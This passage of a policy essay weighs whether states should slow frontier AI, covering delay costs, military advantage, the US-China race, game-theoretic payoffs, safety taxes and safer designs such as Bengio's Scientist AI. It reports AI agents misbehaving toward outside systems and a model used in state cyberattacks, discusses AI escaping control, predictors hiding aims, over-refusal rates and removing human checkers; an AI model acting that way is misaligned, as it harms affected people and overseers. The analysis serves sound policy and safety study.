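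The larger the initial risk, the smaller the share of it that a one-year delay would have to remove to be worthwhile. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. If the risk is 5%, the delay would have to remove about a thirty-sixth of it. If the risk is 0.1%, the delay would not be worthwhile even if it eliminated the risk.

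If AI would prevent all deaths instead of a tenth, the required reduction rises to about 0.9 percentage points. Medical progress lost in a one-year delay can't raise it further, because only about 0.9% of Americans die in a year. Estimates of lost output have no such limit, but AI would have to roughly double the economy before the output lost in a year was worth as much as preventing all those deaths.

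Economists can narrow down how much output and how many lives are at stake, but they can say much less about how much safer a year of delay would make AI. Even people who favour slowing down disagree about that. Amodei is much more hopeful about what a year or two of delay would achieve than Larsen and Dean are about one year.

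## The military and strategic value at stake, alone and together

Estimates of lost output and lost lives leave out the risk of falling behind a rival, which worries many governments most. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, in September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up, and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

### Absolute gains and advantage over a rival

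A cancer drug is worth as much to Americans if China has it too, but a weapon is usually worth less. Suppose two armies each send 100 drones against the other's vehicles, and one drone in five hits. Each army loses 20 vehicles. If AI raises one army's hit rate to four in five, that army destroys 80 vehicles and still loses only 20. If both armies get the AI, each loses 80.

An army that gives up this AI alone is in serious trouble, but if two armies both give it up, neither loses any advantage, and in this example each saves 60 vehicles. So the rivalry loss, r, is large here, and the cost of mutual restraint, c, is negative.

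Other military benefits don't depend on the rival going without:

| What better AI might give a state | If it restrains itself alone | If its main rival does too |
|---|---|---|
| An edge over that rival | The rival gets the edge | Neither gains an edge |
| An edge over states outside the agreement | Forgone | Forgone |
| Protection from criminals and terrorists | Forgone | Forgone |
| Fewer deaths among its own troops and among civilians | Forgone | Forgone |
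| The same military strength for less money | Forgone | Forgone |

Only the first row changes when restraint becomes mutual. The other rows are part of c, because a state would give up the benefits they list even under a treaty that everyone kept. For example, a navy would still have to send sailors to clear mines that unmanned ships could have cleared.

Computer security is hard to place in this table. A model that finds flaws in software helps both those who repair the flaws and those who exploit them. If defenders can repair software faster than attackers can exploit it, two states are safer when both have the model, and mutual restraint gives up that safety. If attackers are faster, both states are better off without the model. Which side is faster may change over time, since old software in hospitals and power stations takes years to replace.

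Both sides may also overestimate how much they would lose through mutual restraint. Under a freeze, the leader stays ahead but can't extend its lead, and the follower can't catch up. If American officials expect to extend their lead while Chinese officials expect to close the gap, both will think a freeze would make them give up an advantage. At least one side must be wrong, but each will bargain according to its own forecast.

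### How much AI adds to military strength

Spending is the easiest thing to count. In its 2026 budget request, the Pentagon gave autonomous systems their own category for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion, less than 2% of the total and mostly for drones. The equipment may be worth far more or far less in a war than it costs, and little of the equipment depends on frontier AI.

In Ukraine, autonomous navigation raised the share of attack drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%, according to a 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The main reason is that jamming the radio link no longer stops the drone. These drones run small models on cheap chips, so a limit on training frontier models would not prevent their use.

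The best-known comparison for staff work comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that, with targeting software called Maven, the corps could roughly match the output of the American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, using about 20 people instead of some 2,000. However, the users made the comparison themselves and were comparing exercises with a real war, and better data links and ordinary software probably account for part of the saving.

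Frontier models matter more directly in hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude reported finding didn't work. Models have improved much since then. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved towards their systems. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet and potentially do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A state might want that capability as a weapon, but the developer did not control it in these incidents.

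None of these figures measures what the next generation of frontier models would add to a country's security. Converting a drone's hit rate into dollars requires assuming a particular war, and the value of a hacking model depends on whether the other side has one too.

One absolute gain from better AI could be lower military spending. The Pentagon's budget is about $1 trillion a year. If better AI let the United States keep the same military strength for 10% less (an invented figure), a one-year delay would cost it about $100 billion. That is small compared with most estimates of the economic output at stake, so the military case against restraint depends mainly on relative advantage, where the size of the loss is a matter of judgment.

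### Whether being first would be decisive

Some people think the first state to build very advanced AI would gain what Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. If they are right, r is almost everything a state has, and estimates of GDP hardly matter. *Counter Considerations on AI Arms Races* points out that the usual case for American haste combines several premises, the first of which is that an AI capable of giving a superpower such an advantage is possible.

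The best argument for the claim is that AI helps to build better AI. In a Washington Post column, *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) argues that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building them faster. Thiessen contrasts this with a warning from Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, that a state which falls behind in self-improving AI may never catch up, because its rival's better AI keeps improving faster.

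A short lead that is harmless at today's pace of AI progress could become dangerous at a faster one. Suppose a rival stays exactly six months behind. If AI's capability doubles once a year, the leader's systems are 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to one month, they are 64 times as capable. Capability has no natural unit, so the 64 shouldn't be taken literally.

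Sceptics reply that military technology spreads and that the AI race has no finish line, as the space race had in the Moon landing. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, argues that new weapons have given a temporary battlefield advantage and then spread to every state able to build them. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models has narrowed from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three months.

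The nuclear comparison is useful but not conclusive. The United States did not use its four years as the only nuclear power to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, which suggests that a state can hold a large advantage without being willing or able to make it permanent. A lead in AI might last longer because AI systems could help design better ones, which bombs could not do. But AI should also be easier to copy, since a trained model is a file that a spy could steal.

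In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slightly better frontier model would lead to military domination. Wars also depend on factories, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics, and China is strong in several of these. A country whose AI designs a better submarine still needs a shipyard to build it. Hacking is the most plausible exception, because software can spread in hours, but even a devastating cyberattack might leave the victim's nuclear weapons usable.

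Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's position. Amodei warns that advanced AI could escape human control, yet treats an American lead in it as a source of American power. If the AI is powerful enough to make factories and alliances irrelevant, the state that builds it may not be able to control it.

The claim therefore seems unproven but hard to dismiss. A government that gives it even a 10% chance has good reason to fear coming second. It also has good reason to want a treaty, because its rival has the same fear and might attack or sabotage a country that seemed about to win. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how widely American policymakers and think tanks already treat the competition as zero-sum. This belief makes unilateral restraint very unattractive whether or not it is true.

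### Whether the United States could slow down alone

The length of the American lead is disputed. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay by Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, puts it at six to nine months. A commenter in Abu Baker (2026), *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, compared models on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on October 23, 2026, scored 162, which an American model had first passed exactly six months earlier. The comparison covers only released models, and companies in either country may have better unreleased ones.

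The lead in compute is larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of total capacity at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1. Wang's more recent figure is about 7 to 1.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates the ratio at 9 to 1 and bases his case for pacing on it. He assumes that slowing down would make AI safer and asks only whether the risk to American security would be acceptable. He concludes that it would be, because the United States' real advantage is a lead of several years in compute, not a few months in research.

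American compute is divided among several companies, so the leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as the leading Chinese lab. Research also doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the research speed when both labs' models are equally capable. The leading American lab could then match the Chinese lab's pace with less than a third of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Or it could use twice as much compute for research as the Chinese lab and still increase its lead.

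The remaining compute has military value too. With nine times China's compute, the United States could run roughly nine times as many AI workers, enough to assign several AI defenders to each Chinese AI attacker. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched it, the United States would have 8.5 units left against China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. If three American companies each matched it separately, the ratio would be 15. This argument assumes that the two countries' models are about equally good, since many weak defenders might not stop a much more capable attacker.

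Parrack adds that pacing might not slow a company down at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, so a steadier company might progress just as fast. This is plausible for a mild slowdown, but much less so for one long enough to give safety researchers an extra year or two.

He considers three objections, none of which changes his conclusion, though his own figures show that they have some force.

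China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If three equal Chinese labs combined, the leading American lab's compute advantage would shrink from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, and its research would be less than 10% faster than the combined lab's. The United States would still have 9 times as much compute as China, so it would keep its advantage in deployed AI. To recover the advantage in research, American companies would have to work together, and Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination raise legal problems only the government can solve.

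Export controls might also fail during a US slowdown. The compute lead depends partly on US limits on advanced chip sales to China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between enforcing the controls firmly and trading them away in negotiations with China, and says something in between is more likely. If the leading lab's compute advantage fell from 3.5 times to 2 times, its research would be about 1.4 times as fast instead of 1.9. The United States would still have some room to slow down, but a long slowdown would give China more time to buy, smuggle or make chips.

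The most important objection is that the United States might misjudge the gap and accidentally let China pull ahead. If it fell three months behind and then returned to full speed, at 1.9 times China's pace, it would catch up in a little over three months. But the 1.9 applies only when both sides have equally capable models. If China's models were better, they would speed up Chinese research, and Brose thinks a lead becomes unrecoverable in exactly this situation. The compute advantage therefore protects less well against a large mistake than a small one.

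Parrack's argument thus supports slowing to about China's pace, or somewhat above it, while the compute lead lasts, but it does not show that the United States could stop.

### How much of China's progress depends on American progress

If Chinese labs get much of their progress from American ones, an American slowdown would slow China too. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, therefore ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They distinguish the capability China develops with its own chips, talent and data from the capability it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. They single out distillation because its influence may be large and it is relatively easy to stop. Lifland and colleagues likewise argue, in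 favour of domestic pacing, that it would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this. The follower progresses through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast when the leader is far ahead and slows as the follower catches up.

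In a simplified version, suppose the leader halts when it is 100 units ahead. The follower is six months behind and advancing at 16.7 units a month, of which 13.3 come from copying and 3.3 from its own research. Copying yields less as the gap shrinks. It adds only 6.7 units a month once the gap has halved, and near the end the follower gains little beyond the 3.3 from its own research. It therefore needs about 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would need at its initial speed.

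The 12-month catch-up time, which may reassure a country considering a pause, is an assumption, not a prediction. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI and proposes policies for it, then calculated how much copying would make the two consistent. In the full model, 81% of the follower's initial progress would have to come from copying, but nobody has measured that share. In the simplified version, if only half of the follower's progress came from copying, it would catch up in a little over eight months.

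Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that an American lead is worth little while a state could steal the labs' work. In July 2026 the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts, and a government has far more resources than a start-up. If China stole an AI that could do research by itself, the United States could immediately lose its lead and the time it might have used for safety. Parrack thinks pacing would give labs time to improve their security, but he doubts they would manage it without government help.

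Theft weakens the case for racing more than the case for slowing down. A country that races ahead with poor security pays for research that its rival may steal. It also creates the dangerous system sooner, and after a theft two countries have it.

### A pause, a slower pace or a deal

Amodei still refuses a full pause. He cites the risk that authoritarian states would build AI first, the technology's great benefits, and his belief that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A treaty that China verifiably kept would address the first reason but not the other two. Leicht also prefers pacing, because a country that pauses may have to resume from a worse position.

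Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project on December 1 in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down as well.

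The disagreement is partly about how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He reads Amodei as implying that domestic measures might be enough. But even the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September is longer than most estimates of the lead. Unless China slowed down too, the United States would have to rely on its compute advantage, or on China's dependence on copying, to avoid being overtaken.

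The measures that Amodei actually recommends would use up less of the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates how much they would delay two milestones, an AI as good as the best human AI researchers and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work:

| Measure | Delay to the AI researcher | Delay to AI for nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
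| 14-day wait, Anthropic's current commitment | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

These are medians from a very uncertain model, and they assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic's six-week delay to one stage of training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. A six-month lead could easily absorb the 14-day wait. The longer wait might use up most of that lead if China's progress did not slow at all, so it may not be harmless to American security.

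A mutual pause would avoid this trade-off, and Gan's model shows why both countries could want one. He values a country's survival at 1 and complete strategic control at 4. If both countries race or both pause, each has half the control, worth 2, so each has 3 at stake including survival. He sets the chance of catastrophe at 40% if both race and 10% if both pause, and the cost to each country at 0.8 for racing and 0.2 for pausing. The expected value to each country is then 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 if both race and 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause.

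| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country races** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The table gives the payoff to the row country. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, but neither country gives up any strategic control if both pause, so the relative part of military value doesn't count against a mutual agreement.

Gan invented all these payoffs and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. He also leaves out the absolute gains from better AI, such as better medicine or fewer casualties. In this example, each country would have to value those gains at 2.5, almost as much as everything else it has at stake, for racing to be as good as a mutual pause. Someone who thinks catastrophe is much less likely than 40% would need a far smaller gain to prefer racing.

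China has not welcomed the American proposals. Amodei warned in his September essay that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger for the United States and the world", and Beijing called the appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. China was responding to a plan under which it would cooperate on safety while the United States kept advanced chips away from it, so its reaction is weak evidence of how it would treat an offer of equal restraint. The same month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

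Anthropic has argued that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it first protects its compute advantage. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. These views conflict if the agreement freezes the present gap, because a stronger American position leaves China with less to gain from signing. Salib proposes that the United States threaten to restrict trade to encourage a mutual deal. The ozone treaty also used trade restrictions to put pressure on reluctant countries, but it did not require any of them to remain weaker than a military rival.

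## Whether safer AI designs can replace the systems given up

Premise 5 of the argument from ozone to AI is that nothing replaces the benefits a state forgoes by restraining frontier AI. Developers could try to prove it wrong by making ordinary frontier models safer, or by building AI to a different, inherently less dangerous design. Either would be a substitute, and AI researchers call the added burden of using one the safety tax or alignment tax.

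### The safety tax

The safety tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safer AI system compared with the best less safe one. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, treats these as three separate taxes: the expense of making a model safer, the time this adds before release, and any loss in what the model can do. Refusals of harmless requests are part of the loss in what the model can do, but they work differently from other losses of that kind.

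Leike converts lost performance into money by asking how much extra compute the safer model would need to do as well as its competitor. Suppose the safer model makes more mistakes, but catches up if it answers every question twice and keeps the better answer. Its running costs double, so the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts, but only on a tenth of questions, the tax is 30%. The conversion doesn't work for refusals, because extra compute rarely makes a model answer once it has learned to refuse.

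The tax can also be negative. InstructGPT was an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Leike guesses that developing it cost roughly 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model underneath, and the first attempt took about nine months. But people preferred InstructGPT's responses, even when the GPT-3 model was more than 100 times larger, and companies adopted the method without any law requiring it.

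A positive tax is much harder to sustain in a competitive market. Leike thinks even a 10% tax could lose a company many of its customers over time. If every company had the same 10% tax, none would lose customers to the others, but customers would still pay more. In the terms used for states, a shared tax removes the rivalry loss, r, but not the cost of restraint, c.

### Alexander's estimate for American safety rules

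Some people fear that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead over China. In his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how much of that lead the rules would take away.

Alexander estimated the cost of the rules in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These would require the largest AI companies to publish a safety policy and a document setting out how their models should behave, to protect whistleblowers, to test whether models could help cause mass casualties, and to report dangerous results to the government. He guessed that the testing would cost a company about $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he expected the next big training run to cost. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the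 total closer to 1%. He added another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expected campaigners to ask for next.

If the United States has ten times China's compute and rules add 2% to the cost of training, it can train a model about 9.8 times (10 ÷ 1.02) as large as China's biggest. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each equal proportional increase in compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, the 2% shortens it by three to six days.

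Alexander left out a pause, because most people who want one want it to apply to China too. He also left out laws like the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to check it for discrimination every year. He thinks such laws could do more damage, because they discourage people from using AI, and he expects China to compete mainly on use. Relaxing export controls would also matter far more than safety rules, since by the estimate he cites it could cut the American advantage to about twofold.

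The calculation is convincing for the rules it covers, and even a large error wouldn't change the conclusion much. If the rules doubled the cost of training, the United States could still train a model five times as large. But the proposals of 2026 go much further. They include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use each new model for research, a delay that more compute can't make up for, and a cap on capability, which a company can't avoid by spending more. Alexander's 2% is the cost of testing and disclosure, which might show that a model is dangerous but wouldn't provide a safer one.

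### What safety training and filters cost

The term "safety tax" became common after Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured a large one in *Safety Tax*. They started with a model of 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) that other researchers had already trained to reason step by step. They then trained two versions of it on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, one with short stock refusals and the other with refusals that included long reasoning. They tested each version on difficult mathematics and science questions and on 1,000 new harmful requests.

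| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After training to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With reasoned refusals added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals made the model very safe by this measure, but worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. The safety training took about ten minutes on eight chips, so nearly all of the drawback was lost performance.

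Later work suggests that much of this loss came from a crude training method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes it to training examples written in a style unlike the model's own. Rewriting the short refusals to resemble the model's output improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with training on the originals, without making the model less safe. However, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a slight loss remained in earlier studies even after researchers applied their remedies.

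Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) go further in *SAVeR²*, describing the loss of reasoning ability from safety training as effectively eliminated. At each step of training, they work out which change would make the model safer and which would make it reason better. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety change. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. Two other small models also became much safer, and their general averages rose slightly. These changes in general ability are too small to mean much, since one of the tests has only 30 questions. They also trained a model with 671 billion parameters, whose score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

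But the model also refused more harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tested this with questions that only look dangerous, like "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. The original model refused 4.7% of them and the safer one refused 22.3%. Without extra training on harmless examples, the safer model would have refused 47.7%. Much of the loss in usefulness had shifted from weaker reasoning to more refusals, which mainly affect people such as virologists and security engineers whose ordinary work sounds alarming.

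Filters that run alongside a finished model can require less compute. Anthropic describes one that adds about 1% to the compute needed to run its model Claude. A detector that uses very little compute reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a more powerful classifier. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the system refuses 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, none got it to answer all eight forbidden test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The 0.05% isn't comparable with the 22.3%, because very few ordinary requests look dangerous.

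So the tax for stopping people from misusing a model now seems small. But a government that restrains AI for fear of losing control of it worries that the model may pursue aims nobody gave it. Neither a refusal test nor a misuse filter can rule this out. No reliable solution exists yet, so nobody has been able to measure its tax.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, proposes to avoid the problem by building AI without aims. This "Scientist AI" would estimate how likely statements are to be true, and would not act on the world. He and his colleagues introduced the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and his nonprofit, LawZero, is developing it.

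Suppose a builder's press release claims that a bridge is safe. An ordinary language model trained on it learns to imitate press releases. A Scientist AI would record the claim as "the builder said the bridge is safe" and then have to explain why the builder said so, always considering the possibility that the bridge is safe. A user could later ask whether the bridge is safe and get a probability rather than an imitation of what a builder would say.

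Training would also never reward the system for what happens after it gives an answer. Researchers have long worried that an AI rewarded for the accuracy of its future forecasts might try to make the world easier to predict, or lie now to gain resources that would improve its forecasts later. A Scientist AI would only have to explain a fixed set of past data. Separate software would use it to estimate how likely a proposed answer was to cause harm, and would withhold the answer if the risk was too high. The same check could block dangerous actions by ordinary AI agents.

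In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of training would very rarely produce a dangerous system. To cause a disaster that no single error could cause, a predictor would have to understate the danger consistently over many questions. Let R be the largest share of possible predictors that do this at any given level of training error. Training might happen to favour these predictors, but by no more than a factor of C, so the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most C × R. With invented values of one in a trillion for R and one thousand for C, that chance is at most one in a billion.

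Nobody knows either number. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful consequences. But training is very good at finding rare neural networks, since hardly any randomly chosen one predicts well, and planning may help predict a world full of planners. If a network that learned to plan also tended to acquire aims, C could be enormous. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would either have to give false risk estimates, which the training penalises, or show up in the system's written explanations. They concede that the system might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which those explanations would miss.

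The safety argument in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, malicious prompts or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. It also assumes a method for relabelling the training text that LawZero has specified but not completed. The paper acknowledges that its case rests on assumptions, but it also states that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That is plausible for the accuracy of predictions, but it doesn't mean that a predictor is as useful as an agent.

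In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed papers but no working Scientist AI. In April, Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, that LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and hoped for hundreds of millions from governments. A full-sized version of Scientist AI would cost billions. LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and also to retrain existing ones, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components.

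### Narrow systems, limited services and proofs

Systems confined to one domain already exist and work well. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, and its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Such systems can be small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a protein model with 111 million parameters that outperformed the previous leading methods. That model is about 6,000 times smaller than the largest model that Sun and colleagues trained, so a compute cap aimed at frontier models would probably not affect it.

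Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed in 2019 that people could get most of the value of general AI from a collection of limited services. One might translate, another write software and a third design circuits, each with a defined task and budget. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could do nearly anything without containing a single system that pursues long-term goals. Companies now divide work among many AI agents, but these are often copies of one general model rather than the limited services Drexler proposed.

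The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that people should trust powerful AI only when it comes with a mathematical proof of safety. An untrusted AI could search for the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a simple program can do the checking. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues said such a proof would require three things: a mathematical model of the world, an exact statement of what must not happen, and a verifier that checks the AI's plans against both. For an electricity grid, the model would be the equations for power flow, and the statement might be that no line ever carries more than its rated load.

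Engineers have proved some small but important programs correct, including the core of an operating system, and AI is making such proofs much easier to write. Nobody has done anything similar for a frontier model. Bengio was one of Dalrymple's co-authors, but he told 80,000 Hours that it is essentially impossible to write a formula for harm in matters involving people and society. His own design would accept a description of harm in ordinary language and become more cautious when the description was ambiguous. Dalrymple's approach therefore looks more promising for grids and chips than for an AI that negotiates contracts.

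### How the designs do as substitutes

The hard cases under the ozone treaty suggested four tests of a substitute: whether it does the same job, what it costs, how soon it is available and what harm it causes. Substitutes in AI need a fifth test, whether a state that adopts one falls behind a rival that does not.

| Design | Same job? | Extra cost | Available by late 2026? | Harm of its own | Loses ground to a rival? |
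|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Forecasts and advice, but not action | Small, or up to double the compute as a monitor | No, only papers | Misuse and honest mistakes | Yes, where speed or action matters |
| One-domain systems | One job, sometimes better | Usually negative | Yes, in some sciences | Misuse, such as designing toxins | Not in that domain |
| Limited services | Most separate tasks, but not long mixed projects | People's time to connect them | Partly | Someone could join them into an agent | Probably, through slower work |
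| Systems with proofs | Jobs where harm has an exact definition | Unknown, probably high | Only for small programs | False confidence if the world model is wrong | Probably, while proofs are slow |

These are judgments, and the last column is the least certain. Most proposals for restraint would let people keep today's AI agents, so a new design reduces the cost of restraint only if it adds to what those agents can do. Systems built for a single science clearly can. Suppose that restraint would delay medical progress worth $3 trillion and other output worth $1.6 trillion, as in the earlier illustration of a one-year delay. If narrow systems could deliver half the medical progress on time, the loss would fall from $4.6 trillion to $3.1 trillion. The one-half figure is invented and perhaps too high, because developing a drug also involves years of trials and paperwork that a protein model cannot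 do.

Scientist AI could supplement existing agents by monitoring them. Bengio agreed with his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that a monitor as capable as the model it watches would roughly double the compute needed, though he thinks a specialised one could be smaller. By Parrack's estimate, the leading American lab has 3.5 times as much compute as the leading Chinese lab. If the American lab used half of its compute for safety, it would still have 1.75 times as much left for other work, and by his method its research would still be about 1.3 times as fast. If only the Chinese lab used half of its compute for safety, the rest would fall from two sevenths of the American lab's compute to one seventh. The United States could therefore adopt a substitute that uses a fairly large amount of compute without a treaty and keep its lead, while China would have much more reason to insist that both countries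 adopt it.

### Whether tools lose to agents

Customers and armies may want the autonomy that these designs leave out. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that AIs that act by themselves (agents) will be more intelligent and more economically valuable than AIs that only give information (tools).

The economic argument is that people slow the system down. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to prepare a plan and a person takes one hour to check it. If the AI becomes 100 times as fast, the job takes about 65 minutes, 60 of which are the person's check. Removing the person would then make the work about 12 times as fast. The better the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the checker, especially if the checker has stopped catching mistakes. Gwern points to chess, where people working with computers eventually lost more games through their own errors than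 they won through their ideas.

Military needs add to the pressure for autonomy. Gwern notes that the US Air Force has struggled to recruit enough pilots to supervise its drones, and that the Pentagon has gradually moved towards weapons whose actions people would review only afterwards. Commanders want systems that can strike a target, rather than only report its location after a delay. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, says that companies in civilian markets are also making AI more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

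Gwern's argument about intelligence is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem. It can also behave like a tool when acting doesn't help, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

Bengio disputes the argument about intelligence more than the one about value. Although choosing an experiment is a different problem from predicting its result, he argues that a good predictor can also estimate how much an experiment would teach. It could learn about actions from records of what other agents did. He adds that the first stage of training today's models, learning to predict text, already works better than the later stage, which rewards them for results. He thinks Scientist AI might even be more capable, because it would have to reason in steps that someone can check. Wiblin doubted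 this, since companies would presumably be investing in the idea if it were true. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were too busy competing with each other to try a different approach.

Bengio largely accepts the objection about value and wants to build an agent after all. Software could query the predictor for an action that would probably achieve a user's goal without causing harm, and then take that action. He expects the same kind of mathematical guarantee to hold, but the safety case he and his colleagues published in 2026 covers the predictor and excludes agents. States would be giving up agents, so this agent would be a closer substitute than the predictor, but so far Bengio has only outlined it and has not published a safety argument for it.

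Gwern's argument is also largely about competition. An army that keeps people in control is at a disadvantage if its enemy does not, but if both do, neither gains an advantage. States already accept slower decisions where a mistake would be catastrophic. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, would control any decision to use nuclear weapons (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents. Even under mutual restraint, though, a business would still need people to do work that an agent could have done, and that lost convenience is part of c.

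Autonomy and generality are also separable. The attack drones in Ukraine steer themselves using small models with no knowledge of chemistry or law, and a protein model has detailed knowledge of one subject but does nothing on its own. The systems that people most fear losing control of combine broad ability with independent action. A treaty could allow either one alone and forbid highly capable systems that combine them. This limit would be hard to enforce because it takes little work to connect a capable tool to software that carries out its suggestions. The forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* acknowledges that people could turn safe components into dangerous agents, but argues that every approach to AI safety faces this danger, so it is no reason to abandon tools.

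### Sharing a safer design

A state would lose less by adopting a safer design if its rival adopted it too, so it may want to give the design away. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and they made an accidental war less likely.

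AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the technology itself. Training on people's preferences, the method behind InstructGPT, was meant to make models safer and also made them much more useful. Bucknall and colleagues therefore think rivals could most safely cooperate on ways to verify agreements and on common protocols. Scientist AI might present the same problem. If Bengio is right that it would be more capable than current designs, companies would have a commercial reason to adopt it, but the leading country would be reluctant to share it.

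### Evidence of safety at high capability

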